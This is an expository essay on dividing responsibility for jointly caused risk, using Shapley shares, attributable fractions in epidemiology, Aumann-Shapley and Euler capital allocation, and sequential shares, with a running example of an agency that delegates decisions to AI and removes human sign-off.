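Cox applied the same reasoning to the study of disease in the 1980s. In 1984 he proposed a share for each factor in a jointly caused risk. A year later, in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, Cox (1985) used game theory to give a general method. He wrote of "risk externalities", which arise when factors interact. Like Shapley, he justified his measure as the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, in his case three axioms of "risk accounting".

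The agency's table gives the risk for every combination of steps, but a doctor with one sick patient knows only how often disease occurs in groups of people. Cox's 1984 article considered the errors that come from using group data when facts about the individual are unknown. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, show that group data are enough under certain assumptions. Their example, which uses rates from a study in Norway, is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer.

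| Exposure | Risk of lung cancer | Risk above baseline, v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12% | 0 |
| Smoking only | 0.95% | 0.83 |
| Asbestos only | 0.67% | 0.55 |
| Both | 4.51% | 4.39 |

The risk to a worker with both exposures is 4.51%. Without smoking, it would have been 0.67%, so the removal effect of smoking is 3.84 percentage points, or 85% of the total. The removal effect of asbestos is 3.56 points, or 79%, so the two removal effects add up to 164%. The stand-alone effects add up to only 31%, because 3.01 of the 4.39 excess points appear only when a person has both exposures.

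Luo and colleagues assign 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to the worker's background risk. The first two figures are Shapley shares of the excess risk, although Luo and colleagues derive them differently. With only two factors, a Shapley share is the average of the stand-alone and removal effects. For smoking this is (0.83 + 3.84)/2 = 2.335 points, and for asbestos it is (0.55 + 3.56)/2 = 2.055. Dividing these and the baseline risk of 0.12 by the total risk of 4.51 gives the three percentages.

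Luo and colleagues sort people into types according to what would have happened to them under each combination of exposures, and divide responsibility separately for each type. They assign all the responsibility to one exposure if only that exposure matters for a person, and half to each if both matter.

| Type of person | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Proportion of cancers among workers with both exposures |
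|---|---|---|---|
| Gets cancer only with both exposures | 50% | 50% | 66.7% to 78.9% |
| Gets cancer whenever they smoke | 100% | 0% | 6.2% to 18.4% |
| Gets cancer whenever they have asbestos exposure | 0% | 100% | 0% to 12.2% |
| Gets cancer with either exposure | 50% | 50% | 0% to 12.2% |
| Gets cancer anyway | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

Nobody can tell which type a patient is, because each person has only one combination of exposures. Most of the proportions in the last column are ranges, because several mixtures of types would produce the same four rates. The average responsibility is still a single number, which seems surprising.

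Uncertainty about the mixture of people doesn't affect smoking's average share. Suppose we replace two people, one for whom only smoking matters and one for whom only asbestos matters, with one who needs both exposures to get cancer and one for whom either is enough. In both pairs, smoking alone would give one person cancer, asbestos alone would give one person cancer, and the two exposures together would give it to both people, so we can't tell from the rates which pair is real. Smoking's average share is also the same, because it is responsible for 100% of one case and none of the other in the original pair, and 50% of each in the new pair. All the mixtures that fit the data differ only by exchanges of this kind, so they all give the same average.

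Additivity has a practical advantage. Each type has its own risk function, which is either 0 or 1 for every combination of exposures, and the percentages in the table are its Shapley shares. The population's rates are averages of these functions. Because the Shapley rule is additive, dividing the average risk gives the same result as averaging the individual shares, and only the first calculation is possible with real data.

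The answer still assumes that the groups are comparable, so that smokers do not differ from non-smokers in some other way that affects cancer. It also assumes that neither exposure ever protects anybody. The rates fit this assumption but can't prove it, since an exposure could protect a few people while harming many more. Luo and colleagues also assume that smoking and asbestos exposure do not cause each other. That assumption would be doubtful for the agency, where officials who get used to approving AI drafts may find it easier to give up the sign-off. The assumption that no step protects would also be doubtful if dissolving the staff might provoke a strike that brings the sign-off back.

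The equal split is a different kind of assumption, because no data could confirm it. Luo and colleagues try three other rules on the same rates. One gives more weight to the worker's own vulnerability, another to smoking and the third to the workplace.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| More weight on background | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
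| Harder on smoking | 61.15% to 62.37% | 35.23% to 36.45% | 2.39% |
| Harder on the workplace | 40.20% to 41.42% | 56.19% to 57.41% | 2.39% |

The last two rules give ranges because the exchange between types now changes the average. The ranges are only about 1.2 percentage points wide, so not knowing the mix of types matters much less than the choice of rule, which determines whether smoking or asbestos gets the larger share. Luo and colleagues leave that choice to experts in law or medicine. The choice matters so much here because most of these cancers needed both exposures. When they raise the risk from asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4% and keep the other rates the same, asbestos gets the larger share under all four rules. The symmetry axiom affects the shares more when interactions are larger, and at the agency, interactions account for nine of the 12 points.

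### Donors who each take full credit

Some supporters of the Shapley share want to use it to decide what to do, as well as to divide a harm or risk that already exists. Sempere's *Shapley values*, a 2019 essay for effective altruists, begins with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each takes marginal credit for all 15 units, because P needs both donations. If one funds Q and the other R, each takes credit for only 10, although the total is 20. Donors who try to maximise their own marginal credit will therefore prefer the worse result. Their Shapley shares are 7.5 each if they fund P and 10 each if they fund Q and R, so the better result gives each donor more credit.

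In another of the essay's examples, saving a life takes four organisations that spend $5,000 each. Each can report that it saves a life for $5,000, but saving another life would cost $20,000. If each instead claimed its Shapley share, a quarter of a life, it would report the correct cost of $20,000 per life. In a further example, ten people each reproduce and release GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley rule assigns each a tenth of the harm.

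These cases are convincing as evidence about credit, but the donor case has a gap as an argument about choice. Alice and Bob compare their credit in two situations, though neither can choose between those situations alone, because the other donor also acts differently in each. Bob can choose only where his own $1,000 goes. If Alice has already paid into P, his money produces 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, so he should complete P. If he went by his Shapley shares, 7.5 for P and 10 elsewhere, he would abandon P, and the total would be 10 units instead of 15. If Alice has funded Q, Bob should fund R, because half the cost of P buys nothing. If he doesn't know what she will do, P is the better choice only if the chance that she backs it is above two-thirds. This is all ordinary marginal reasoning with better information about the other donor.

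Marginal reasoning still leaves the coordination problem that Parfit described, since both donors will back P if each expects the other to. They can avoid this by talking. If they act as one donor with $2,000, they choose between 15 units and 20, and they can compare those totals without dividing them into shares.

The dispute continued with *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later post on an online forum for effective altruists. In its example, three teams work on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and only one needs to succeed. The chance that a particular team is the only one to succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The three teams' figures sum to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. The post concludes that marginal reasoning undervalues the work and that the Shapley value, about 29% per team here, is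 "indisputably correct" for cooperation. A footnote adds that this depends on earlier decisions, such as whether credit goes to groups or to individuals. Splitting one participant into several can change everyone's share.

One reader replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that is certain the other two will try. If the others are still deciding, and may be reasoning in the same way, the right figure is higher. If neither of them tries, it is 50%. Teams with the same goals can also agree on how many should go ahead. The reader supposed that a success is worth 8 units and that each attempt costs 2. The expected gain after costs is then 2 units with one or two teams, but only 1 unit with three. With three possible teams, each has a Shapley share of a third of a unit. If every team took part whenever its share was positive, all three would, and they would lose half of the possible gain.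 If a success were worth 6 units instead, each share would be −0.25 and no team would take part, although a single team could expect to gain 1 unit.

Defenders of Shapley shares can answer that the calculation should include only people whose decisions are still open, and that a group that decides together should count as one participant. If that leaves a single participant, its Shapley share equals its marginal contribution. This removes the errors, but it also means the group is no longer dividing the risk and is comparing totals again.

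Shapley credit is more useful when people respond to credit and cannot confer. If Alice and Bob each wanted the largest possible Shapley share, both would give separately, whatever they expected the other to do. By giving separately, Bob would get 10 instead of 7.5 if Alice backed P, and 10 instead of nothing if she did not. The same is true for Alice, so they would reach the total of 20. But the same incentive would break up Parfit's team of four indispensable rescuers, because the one who could save fifty people elsewhere would get credit for 25 lives by staying and 50 by leaving. A funder who wants to reward people by Shapley share therefore first has to know whether their joint project is worth more than what they could do separately.

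## Average shares and delegation that comes in degrees

Shapley shares require the whole table of risks, which few real agencies will have. The equal share needs only the total, and gives each of the first agency's steps 4 points. Proportional rules need only one set of marginal contributions, which they scale to sum to 12. Scaled removal effects are 3, 5.5 and 3.5, as before, and scaled stand-alone effects are 4, 8 and 0.

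With twenty steps, either proportional rule needs only 21 entries, one for the total and one for each step. These rules are also easy to explain, and nobody has to estimate the risk of combinations the agency would never try.

But each rule ignores something. The equal share would assign 4 points to a step that did nothing. Scaled stand-alone effects assign nothing to C, the dissolving of the trained staff, although undoing C would save 7 points. Scaling also fails when interactions are so extreme that every effect is zero. Both of the second agency's removal effects are zero, and so are all the stand-alone effects when a harm needs every step.

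The choice of rule can change the order of the steps as well as the size of their shares. The Shapley rule ties A and C at 3 points, but C ranks ahead of A under scaled removal effects and far behind it under scaled stand-alone effects. Epidemiologists found the same problem when they compared Shapley shares with a newer, proportional rule in a hypothetical case with three exposures. The two methods ranked the exposures differently, partly because the proportional rule ignored some interactions and partly because it weighted the exposures unequally. They preferred Shapley shares until the proportional rule's properties were better understood. This is a reason for caution about the proportional rule, but it does not show that the Shapley ranking is the true one.

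### Steps taken by degrees

Up to this point, each step has been all or nothing. A real agency could let AI draft a third of its decisions, drop the sign-off for small claims only, or keep half of its trained staff. Let a, b and c be the degrees to which the agency has taken steps A, B and C, each between 0 and 1. The simplest formula that fits the risk table is

R = a + 2b + 2ab + 4bc + 3abc.

The coefficients are the interaction terms. R is linear in each degree, and setting every degree to 0 or 1 gives back the eight entries of the table. Owen (1972) introduced formulas of this type in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. R is also the expected risk if the three steps happen independently with probabilities a, b and c.

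If the agency takes every step halfway, R is 3.375 points, or 28% of the full 12. Halving all the degrees cuts each two-step term to a quarter and the three-step term to an eighth, so most of the risk is added as the degrees rise from one half to one.

The gradient of R lists how fast the risk rises as each degree increases while the other two stay fixed:

- for a: 1 + 2b + 3bc
- for b: 2 + 2a + 4c + 3ac
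- for c: 4b + 3ab

At full delegation, where every degree is 1, these rates equal the removal effects of 6, 11 and 7. Because R is linear in each degree, the rate is exact for a change of any size in one step's degree. Restoring official sign-off for a tenth of decisions would lower the risk by 1.1 points, and restoring it for all of them would lower it by 11.

Now suppose the agency increases all three degrees together, so that a = b = c = t as t goes from 0 to 1. On a cube whose edges represent the three degrees, this path is the diagonal. The rates along it are 1 + 2t + 3t² for A, 2 + 6t + 3t² for B and 4t + 3t² for C. To average them, we integrate from t = 0 to t = 1:

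- A: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- B: 2 + 3 + 1 = 6
- C: 2 + 1 = 3

These are the Shapley shares. Owen showed that this works for any table of risks. An interaction term of size m that needs k steps adds m × tᵏ⁻¹ to the rate of each of those steps, and the average of tᵏ⁻¹ as t goes from 0 to 1 is 1/k. Each step therefore gets an equal share of the term, m/k.

Several of the figures from earlier sections turn out to be gradients at different points on the same diagonal.

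| Point on the diagonal | A | B | C | Sum | Known as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation (t = 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Stand-alone effects |
| Halfway (t = 0.5) | 2.75 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 11.25 | Banzhaf values |
| Full delegation (t = 1) | 6 | 11 | 7 | 24 | Removal effects |
| Average over the diagonal | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | Shapley shares |

The average over the diagonal is the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. It also works when the variables start above zero. Each variable's share is then its change multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line from the starting values to the final ones. The shares sum to the total change because they add up the small increases along that line.

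Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give an example where using only the gradient at the end overshoots that total. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each change by the final gradient gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5. The Aumann-Shapley shares are about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

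The same method can divide changes in the risk of a technical system. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models*, apply it to models of systems that move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters. One motivating case is a system whose chance of failure depends on the failure rates of its components. They measure each parameter's influence on the outcome and stress that "responsibility" here has no moral meaning.

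### What the table of risks leaves open

The formula for R assumes that risk is linear in each degree, and the eight entries cannot confirm this because they describe only complete steps. Suppose the agency could lose half of its trained staff with little harm, because the other half could still train replacements. We can represent this by writing c³ in place of c, since c³ is only one-eighth when c is one-half. The formula becomes

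R = a + 2b + 2ab + 4bc³ + 3abc³.

All eight entries stay the same, so the average over orders still gives 3, 6 and 3. The average over the diagonal now gives 2.6, 4.6 and 4.8, so C has the largest share instead of B. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods always agree only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part, like Owen's, and a separate function of each variable. Outside that class, the two methods are different extensions of the Shapley share.

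The new shares equal those the agency would get from the weighted rule that counts C three times as heavily as the other steps. So people who disagree about weights can sometimes restate their dispute as a factual question about how the harm grows as a step goes further.

But the shares also depend on how the agency measures the degree of a step. If it measured step C by the expertise lost (c³) instead of the number of staff dismissed, the formula would be multilinear again and the diagonal would give 3, 6 and 3, even though the facts were the same. Changing the units or the zero point, as in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the Aumann-Shapley value, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does. A bank can measure the size of an investment in money, but delegation has no equally obvious scale.

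### Euler allocation in finance

Many banks and insurers divide their economic capital, a buffer against large losses, among their business units. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, describes the main method, Euler allocation, which gives each unit its size multiplied by the gradient of the firm's risk with respect to that size. The method relies on risk being proportional to scale, so that doubling every position doubles the capital needed. By Euler's theorem, the units' figures then sum exactly to the total. The gradient also stays constant as all units grow in proportion, so its final value equals its average along this diagonal path, and Euler allocation gives the Aumann-Shapley shares.

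*Euler Allocation for Performance Measurement* (Sen, 2022) gives an example of an insurer with two independent lines whose profits are equally variable. The insurer sets its capital at twice the standard deviation of its total profit, which comes to 100. Alone, each line would need 70.7, so the stand-alone figures sum to 141. Dropping either line would free 29.3, so the removal effects sum to 59. Euler allocation gives each line 50. Because independent losses partly offset each other, the stand-alone figures are too high and the removal effects too low, the reverse of the first agency's case.

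Euler allocations conveniently add up to the total risk, but the stronger argument for them is that they help firms decide which units to expand. Firms often judge their units by return on risk-adjusted capital (RORAC), which is expected profit divided by allocated capital. If a unit's return is higher than the whole firm's, expanding the unit slightly should raise the firm's return. Tasche proved that, when the risk function is smooth, only allocation by the gradient guarantees this for any expected profits. A small expansion raises the firm's return if the ratio of extra profit to extra capital exceeds the firm's existing return, and the gradient measures the extra capital. Removal effects scaled to sum to the total generally lack this guarantee.

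In Sen's example, the first line earns 3 and the second earns 4, so they return 6% and 8% on their allocated capital, and the insurer returns 7% overall. Expanding the second line by a tenth raises the overall return to about 7.04%, while expanding the first by a tenth lowers it to about 6.94%.

Tasche's theorem covers only this objective. Sen supposes that shareholders require a 6% return on capital in the first line and 7.5% in the second, and that the insurer wants to maximise how far its return exceeds that requirement. The first line still looks worse, with an excess of zero compared with 0.25 percentage points for the whole firm. But expanding the first line by a tenth raises the firm's excess to about 0.27 points, because doing so shifts the business towards cheaper capital.

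The choice of risk measure can also produce strange shares. Value-at-Risk at the 99% level is, roughly, the loss that a portfolio has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. Holden (2024), in *Some properties of Euler capital allocation*, considers two independent assets that each have a 0.75% chance of a loss, 200 for the first and 100 for the second. Either asset alone has a Value-at-Risk of zero, since its chance of a loss is below 1%. Together they have a 1.5% chance of losing at least 100, but only a 0.75% chance of losing 200 or more, so their Value-at-Risk is 100. Euler allocation assigns all of it to the second asset and none to the first, which can lose twice as much. These shares are correct for this measure, because slightly reducing the second asset would lower the Value-at-Risk and slightly reducing the first would not. The problem is that Value-at-Risk depends on a single point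 in the range of losses.

### Why Euler allocation fails for interacting steps

At the first agency, the entries of the gradient at full delegation sum to 24, although the risk is 12. The sum exceeds the risk because R contains products of degrees, such as 4bc. Doubling both b and c multiplies this term by four, while doubling two positions in a bank's portfolio only doubles their combined risk. At full delegation, the term's rates of change in b and c are each 4, so they sum to 8, twice the term's value. For a product of three degrees, the rates sum to three times the term's value. Only the parts of R that belong to a single step behave as Euler allocation requires.

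In *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, Buch and Dorfleitner show that gradient shares sum to the total if and only if risk is proportional to scale. Tasche's argument that only the gradient gives the right signal does not depend on that condition. For interacting steps, then, the shares that correctly guide small changes do not sum to the total, and adjusting them so that they do would change the signal they give.

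Suppose that at full delegation step A saves the agency 7 units of money, B saves 9 and C saves 8, and that each saving is proportional to the degree of the step. The agency saves 24 units for 12 points of risk, or 2 units per point. Dividing each saving by the gradient gives 1.2 units per point for A, 0.8 for B and 1.1 for C. All three are below 2, which correctly indicates that cutting back any of the steps by a tenth would raise the overall ratio. Rehiring a tenth of the trained staff, for example, would reduce the savings to 23.2 and the risk to 11.3, raising the ratio to 2.05. Dividing by the Shapley shares instead gives 2.3, 1.5 and 2.7, which wrongly suggests that only B should be cut back. All three steps can be below average because each makes the others more dangerous, so cutting back any one of them also removes some of the shared risk.

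### Large changes

The gradient is reliable for small changes, but it can mislead when several units make large changes at once. Buch, Dorfleitner and Wimmer (2011), in *Risk capital allocation for RORAC optimization*, describe a firm with two divisions. Headquarters calculates the risk, and each manager knows how much profit more business would bring. The divisions start at sizes 1.5 and 1.7, and the firm's return is 18.451%. The return on a little extra business is 20.775% in the first division and 17.647% in the second, so the first expands to 1.85 and the second shrinks to 1.55. The firm's return then falls to 18.410%, because both divisions have overshot the best size of about 1.66 each, where the return would have been 18.508%. At the new sizes the signals reverse, which can send both divisions back to their starting sizes, and the cycle can repeat forever.

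Buch and colleagues correct this by adding a charge for risk that grows with the square of the change, so a larger expansion needs a higher expected return. Starting from the same sizes, the firm reaches 18.506% after one round and 18.508% after two. The gains are tiny in this example, but the same error is large for the agency. At full delegation, the gradient predicts that halving all three degrees would save half of 24 points and leave no added risk. In fact, 3.375 points would remain, close to the 3.75 given by a second-order estimate, which also accounts for how the gradient changes.

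A signal can also go out of date. Holden notes that a firm may be unable to leave an investment when the rest of its portfolio changes, and recommends averaging the expected capital over the whole commitment. In one example, an investment returns 4.4% on its capital given the present portfolio but 5.1% on average over its two years. An agency would face a similar problem with step C, because rebuilding a trained staff takes time and the sign-off might disappear before the staff were back.

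### Dividing credit among 1.67 million users

Averaging over the diagonal can also divide an outcome among far more participants than the usual Shapley calculation can. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) does this for social phenomena. Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate crowds, and want to know which simulated agents drove an event such as a surge of attention. Earlier studies computed Shapley shares for at most about a thousand such agents, because the method requires evaluating many different subsets of agents.

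The million agents in the new study are real users of the social network Bluesky. The researchers recorded public activity there for 14 days in April 2026, which gave them 1,671,587 active users, and chose five topics. For each topic, they described each user by three numbers, based on the logarithms of the user's followers, posts on the topic and replies received. They combined everyone's numbers into four measures of the whole network: an average, an index of "heat", and two measures of inequality between users. The heat index rises with the product of average reach, average activity and average replies.

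For heat, the Aumann-Shapley value reduces to a proportional rule. One-third of the total goes to users in proportion to their reach, one-third in proportion to their posts and one-third in proportion to their replies, all on the logarithmic scale. Computing these shares for a million users takes about 9 milliseconds, while estimating ordinary Shapley shares from 1,000 random orders took about 15 minutes on the same machine.

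For their main finding, the researchers compared the full network with samples of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, a method they think plausibly approximates how small studies choose their agents. The shares of heat for a technology topic were as follows:

| Users, by number of followers | All 1.67 million users | 100 visible users | 100 random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
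| Next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% | 9.7% |
| Remaining 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 89.5% |

In the sample of visible users, the share of the top 1% was too high for every topic and every measure, by 55 to 70 percentage points for the two measures of inequality.

The researchers also ask whether multiplying all the shares from a small sample by one number could correct them. They prove that it can if the measure is an average of users' separate contributions, but that it can fail if those contributions interact. Their smallest example has three agents with values of 1, 1 and 2 and a measure based on the products of pairs. The shares are 30%, 30% and 40% in the full group, but 50% each in a sample of only the first and third agents. Correcting the first agent's share takes a factor of 3/5, while correcting the third's takes 4/5. No single factor works in the first agency either, where the Shapley shares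 of steps A and C are 1 and 0 with only those two in place, but 3 and 3 once B is added.

The study's results suggest that how users are sampled matters more than how many are sampled, although its abstract concludes that attribution at full scale is "a requirement" for measures with interactions. With 10,000 users, samples of visible people still gave the top 1% an average of 10.7% of the heat, while random samples gave 4.2%, close to the true 3.7%. With 100,000 random users, the figure was 3.9%. The researchers acknowledge that most of the distortion comes from how the sample was chosen. Their theorem shows only that rescaling fails for particular measures with interactions, and they leave open whether it fails for all of them.

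The meaning of the shares is less certain than their arithmetic. The study describes them as a way to divide a measure and does not claim that the outcome would have changed without a given user. Someone who never posted about a topic still receives a share, because the formula counts followers. For the plain average, each of the three groups has the same share across all five topics, to a tenth of a percentage point, which suggests that the shares mostly reflect follower counts. The rankings also depend heavily on the starting point. Measuring from zero or from the average user produced almost identical rankings, but measuring from the first day's activity produced a ranking with almost no relation to either (a rank correlation of 0.08).

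The researchers tested the method on three simulations that used language models, with only 10, 20 and 1,000 agents. In the two smaller simulations, the method's rankings largely agreed with estimated Shapley shares. They also removed the highest-ranked agents to see how far the measured risk fell. Ranking agents by removal effects did about as well in all three simulations, so the test gives no reason to prefer the Aumann-Shapley value for choosing which agents to remove.

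The method is fast because the researchers wrote the formulas for heat and inequality themselves and could calculate the gradient at any point. An agency with twenty delegation steps has no such formula. To use the diagonal, it would first have to estimate the risk of taking every step a quarter or half of the way, and it may have even less evidence about those states than about the complete steps.

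## Shares that follow the order of events

A step's chronological share is the risk it added when the agency took it, given the steps already in place. It uses only the entries in the table of risks for combinations the agency has had in place, which helps if the agency knows little about half-taken steps or combinations it never tried. If the first agency let AI draft decisions (A), then dropped the official sign-off (B), then dissolved its trained staff (C), the shares are 1 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C. In the order C, B, A, they would be 0 for C, 6 for B and 6 for A.

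Both sets of shares sum to 12, and the same is true for any risk function and any order. Let S₀ be the empty set and Sₖ the set of the first k steps, so that the kth step's share is v(Sₖ) − v(Sₖ₋₁). The shares of all n steps then sum to

[v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)] = v(Sₙ) − v(S₀).

Each intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Since v(S₀) is zero, only the total risk remains. For the order A, B, C, the sum is (1 − 0) + (5 − 1) + (12 − 5) = 12.

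With twenty steps, the rule uses only twenty entries of the table. The agency still has to estimate the risk in each of those situations, but all of them actually occurred.

A step's chronological share also stays fixed once the agency has taken that step. A's chronological share stays at 1 point, while its Shapley share is 1 point when A is the only step, 2 once B follows and 3 once C follows. Under Shapley, the risk assigned to AI drafting therefore triples because of what other managers did.

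### Charging the last step

In the order A, B, C, step C's share is 7 of the 12 points. All 7 depend on B as well as C, so it is not obvious that C's manager should answer for all of them.

The best argument for charging C is that its manager chose between a risk of 5 points and one of 12. AI was already drafting decisions and carrying them out, which anyone dissolving the staff could have checked. Nobody who approved A or B had faced that choice. A Shapley share of 3 is less than half of the 7 points that C's manager added. Charging managers for the rise in risk when they act makes each one account for the full effect of the decision, given what others have already done.

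The best argument against the rule is that the shares depend on timing that doesn't affect the final danger. A manager who wants a small share for dissolving the staff can do so early, while officials still handle every case. C's share is then zero, and whoever later drops the sign-off is charged with the 4 points that B and C create together. When steps are substitutes, the first step gets the larger share instead. At the second agency, which gave two tasks to the same possibly faulty model, the first handover gets all 10 points and the second gets none. If the agency approves both on the same day, the rule doesn't determine their shares.

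Experiments on blame suggest that people care less about the order itself than about what the last person knew. The psychologist Barbara Spellman had proposed that people see an event as more of a cause the more it changes the probability of the outcome, which is close to the idea behind chronological shares. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested this with 41 participants, who judged invented teams of three athletes. Each athlete scored from 0 to 10, and a team needed 15 points to qualify. When the first two scores had settled the result, participants gave the third athlete less blame or credit. If all three had the same low score and the team was certain to fail before the third performed, the third got about two points less blame than the others on a ten-point scale.

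In a second experiment, participants learned that the athletes did not know one another's scores. The discount for equal scores disappeared, and it made no difference whether the athletes performed in turn or at the same time. This supports attributing the risk to a manager who dissolved the staff knowing the sign-off was gone, but not to a department that nobody had told.

Even in the first experiment, probability did not fully explain how people assigned blame. A third athlete who performed badly got more blame than one who performed well, although neither could have changed the result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also cite a study in which someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash. People named the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made death certain. Dividing the probability of death chronologically would assign all of it to the poison.

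### Sequential attributable fractions

In epidemiology, an attributable fraction is the proportion of disease cases that would not have occurred without a given risk factor. In 1995 Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced a sequential version, which measures the further reduction from removing one factor after others have been removed. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, repeat Eide and Gefeller's example of chronic cough. Smoking accounts for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%. If smoking is taken first, dust's share is the remaining 10.0%.

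Shares assigned without a sequence can sum to more than the joint fraction. In a study of childhood astrocytoma, a brain tumour, birthweight and the mother's consumption of processed lunch meat together accounted for 0.791 of cases. After adjusting each factor for the other, the researchers attributed 0.558 to birthweight and 0.521 to the meat. These sum to 1.079, more than the joint fraction and more than all the cases. If we treat each adjusted figure as the effect of removing that factor first and assign the remainder to the other factor, the shares sum to 0.791. Removing birthweight first gives 0.558 to birthweight and 0.233 to the meat, and removing the meat first gives 0.521 to the meat and 0.270 to birthweight.

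These sequences run in the order of removal, which can reverse the result. If the first agency undoes A, then B, then C, the risk falls by 6 points, then 6, then 0. Each step gets the same share when the steps are *taken* in the order C, B, A. A step's share is its removal effect if it is removed first and its stand-alone effect if it is added first. For step A, these are 6 points and 1 point.

Someone also has to choose the sequence. Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the factor that has the largest individual fraction, and also proposed averaging over all orders, as the Shapley rule does. Ko, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors*, recommend the average because any one sequence can seem arbitrary.

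Mason and Tu want the sequence to follow the causal order instead. Smoking in pregnancy can lower a baby's birthweight, and low birthweight can raise the risk of a mild intellectual disability, but birthweight cannot affect whether the mother smoked. They therefore attribute part of the harm from low birthweight to smoking. Methods that ignore the sequence leave this out because they hold the frequency of one factor fixed while removing the other.

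In Mason and Tu's first numerical example, 1,250 people are exposed to an earlier factor, and 500 of them also have a later one. The earlier factor makes the later one 1.2 times as likely, so Mason and Tu divide the 500 by 1.2, which gives about 417, to remove that influence. The earlier factor gets its whole effect, 26.67% of cases, including the part that works through the later factor. The later factor gets 18.33%, calculated from the corrected numbers. The two shares add up to the joint fraction of 45%.

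The separate figures add up in this example because the factors do not interact. In another example, two factors jointly account for 22 of 42 cases, but the separate figures cover only 14, and Mason and Tu assign the other 8 to the interaction. The gap arises because they calculate the later factor's effect while the earlier one is still present. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020) avoid this gap by comparing two hypothetical populations at each stage, one without the earlier factors and one without the next factor as well. The intermediate populations then cancel, as in the proof above, so the shares add up to the joint total.

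Ferguson and colleagues also show that risk factors need not be removed in causal order. Exercise can lower blood pressure, so one policy could get people to exercise first, but another could treat blood pressure first and leave people inactive. The researchers therefore modelled how risk factors affect one another and still averaged over removal orders. They sampled 10,000 orders for ten risk factors in a stroke study covering 32 countries. Including effects that pass through other factors raised the average share of physical inactivity from 16.5% to 19.5% and lowered that of high blood pressure from 23.8% to 23.0%, while the total stayed at 88.6%.

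This answers Mason and Tu where the aim is prevention, since planners can choose what to remove first. It is a weaker answer when explaining harm that has already happened, because the events took place in only one order. A single sequence is also useful when earlier programmes are already in place. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) gives an example in which removing diabetes would prevent a further 2.3% of strokes if smoking and high blood pressure had already been removed, while the average for diabetes over all orders is 3.9%. A planner who has already dealt with smoking and high blood pressure should use 2.3%.

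### Averaging over feasible orders

A compromise between using one order and averaging over all of them is to average only over the orders that could have happened. Suppose the first agency's software can carry out a decision without sign-off only if AI drafted it. Then B cannot come before A, which leaves three of the six orders.

| Feasible order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
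| A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 8.67 | 2.33 |

The ordinary Shapley shares were 3, 6 and 3. B's share rises because B can no longer come first, and a step that makes others more dangerous adds more risk the later it comes. A's share falls to its stand-alone effect of 1 point. This is awkward, because the only change is that A is now a precondition for B, which seems a reason to hold A more responsible.

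Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed this average in 1992. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) explains that the usual symmetry axiom cannot apply here because it requires every set of players to be possible. Faigle and Kern replaced it with "hierarchical strength", which depends on how often a player comes last among the members of a set. In the agency's three-way interaction term, B comes last in two of the three feasible orders, C in one and A in none. B therefore gets 2 points, C gets 1 and A gets 0.

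Giving the feasible orders equal weight is another choice. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) treats equal weighting as one case of a family of rules that allow any probabilities for the orders. If the agency picked each step at random from those open to it, it would start with A or C equally often. The order C, A, B would then have a probability of one-half and the other two a quarter each, and the shares would be 1, 9.25 and 1.75.

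According to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), Robert Weber proved that these weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy adding-up, additivity (in a slightly stronger form), the null-player condition and a monotonicity condition, which prevents negative shares when no step ever lowers the risk. The chronological share puts all the weight on one order, and the Shapley share spreads it evenly over all of them. Anyone who accepts Weber's conditions can therefore disagree only about the weights.

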